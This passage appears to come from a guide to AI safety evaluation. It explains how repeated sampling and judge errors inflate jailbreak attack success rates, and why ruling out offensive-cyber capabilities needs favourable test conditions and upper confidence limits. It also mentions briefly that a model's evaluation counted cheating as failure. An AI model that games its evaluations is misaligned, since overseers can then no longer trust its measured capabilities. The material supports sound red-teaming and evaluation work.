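Repeated attempts alone can account for most of a jailbreak's apparent strength. In another experiment, sampling 50 responses to requests with no jailbreak gave an ASR of 83% on a small Llama 2 model. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study reached 88% on that model, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap is approximate. But a new jailbreak should at least beat repetition with the same number of attempts.

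The second condition fails if the requests aren't harmful or the judge makes mistakes. One set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about the paid subscription model of adult websites. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities had an answer that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on such requests isn't evidence that a model is unsafe.

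The judge's errors bias the rate in a predictable way. If α is the true success rate for single responses, the expected measured rate is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose two models both comply with half the requests, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. If its TPR and FPR are 90% and 30% on the first model and 76% and 16% on the second, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The first model looks considerably less safe although the two are equally safe. A team that knows the judge's error rates on each model can correct for this:

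α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction gives 50% for both models. It requires human labels for a sample of each model's responses, because a judge's error rates may differ between models. In an earlier study, for example, judges often mistook a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response but seldom made that mistake with other models.

Repeated sampling greatly increases the effect of judge errors on the attack success rate (ASR). If a model refuses every time and the judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes, the one-shot ASR is 1%. If an attack succeeds when the judge counts any of 392 responses as a success, and the judge's errors are independent, the ASR is 98%. In practice a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar responses, so the effect would be smaller, but someone should still read the responses counted as successes before reporting a best-of-many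 rate.

### Ruling a capability in or out

A single genuine success shows that a model can do something. Showing that it can't is much harder, because a failure may be due to poor instructions, missing tools or too few attempts, and someone outside the company may later find a better method.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly a negative result can become outdated. In an earlier RAND study, AI tools did not produce a statistically significant improvement in people's performance on hacking challenges, and participants almost never solved the harder ones. Sperisen's team then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can act on a computer, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. The models had improved since the RAND study, but the definition of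 success had also changed, from how much a model helps a person to what it can do mostly on its own.

To rule out a capability, an evaluator should test the model under the most favorable reasonable conditions. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* does something like this by reporting the success rate with whichever agent software worked best. Such a score is suitable for finding the limit of a model's ability, but not for comparing models that had different numbers of chances. If a model's true success rate is 20% with each of five versions of the software, and it attempts 20 tasks with each version, the best of the five scores will average about 31% through luck alone.

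An evaluator who wants to rule out a capability should also check the upper end of the confidence interval. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, so the safety question is whether a model with a 350-minute horizon would still be low-risk. For Sol, the interval extended to 40 hours even with cheating counted as failure.

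The upper confidence limit on a model's success rate is especially important when a user can make repeated attempts. Suppose a model fails n independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate is at the 95% upper limit, a user who makes another n attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failures in a test are therefore very weak evidence that an attacker would fail in ten attempts. To show with 95% confidence that ten attempts have less than a 10% chance of success, an evaluator would need about 285 attempts without one success.

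Best-case scores and upper limits both raise the estimate of risk. This is reasonable if missing a dangerous capability would be far worse than a false alarm, just as a detector's threshold can be set by how much harm each kind of error does. But false alarms also do harm. They can lead to restrictions that keep a model from people who would use it for defense or medical research, and if a developer repeatedly warns of dangers that don't materialize, people will be less likely to take its next warning seriously.

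Anthropic considered Mythos Preview's hacking abilities so dangerous that it launched a program worth more than $100 million to help secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that skeptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks.

Testing the previous generation of models under the same favorable conditions can help an evaluator avoid overstating a result. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe vulnerabilities from its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, so restricting only the newer model would have done little to limit access to that capability.
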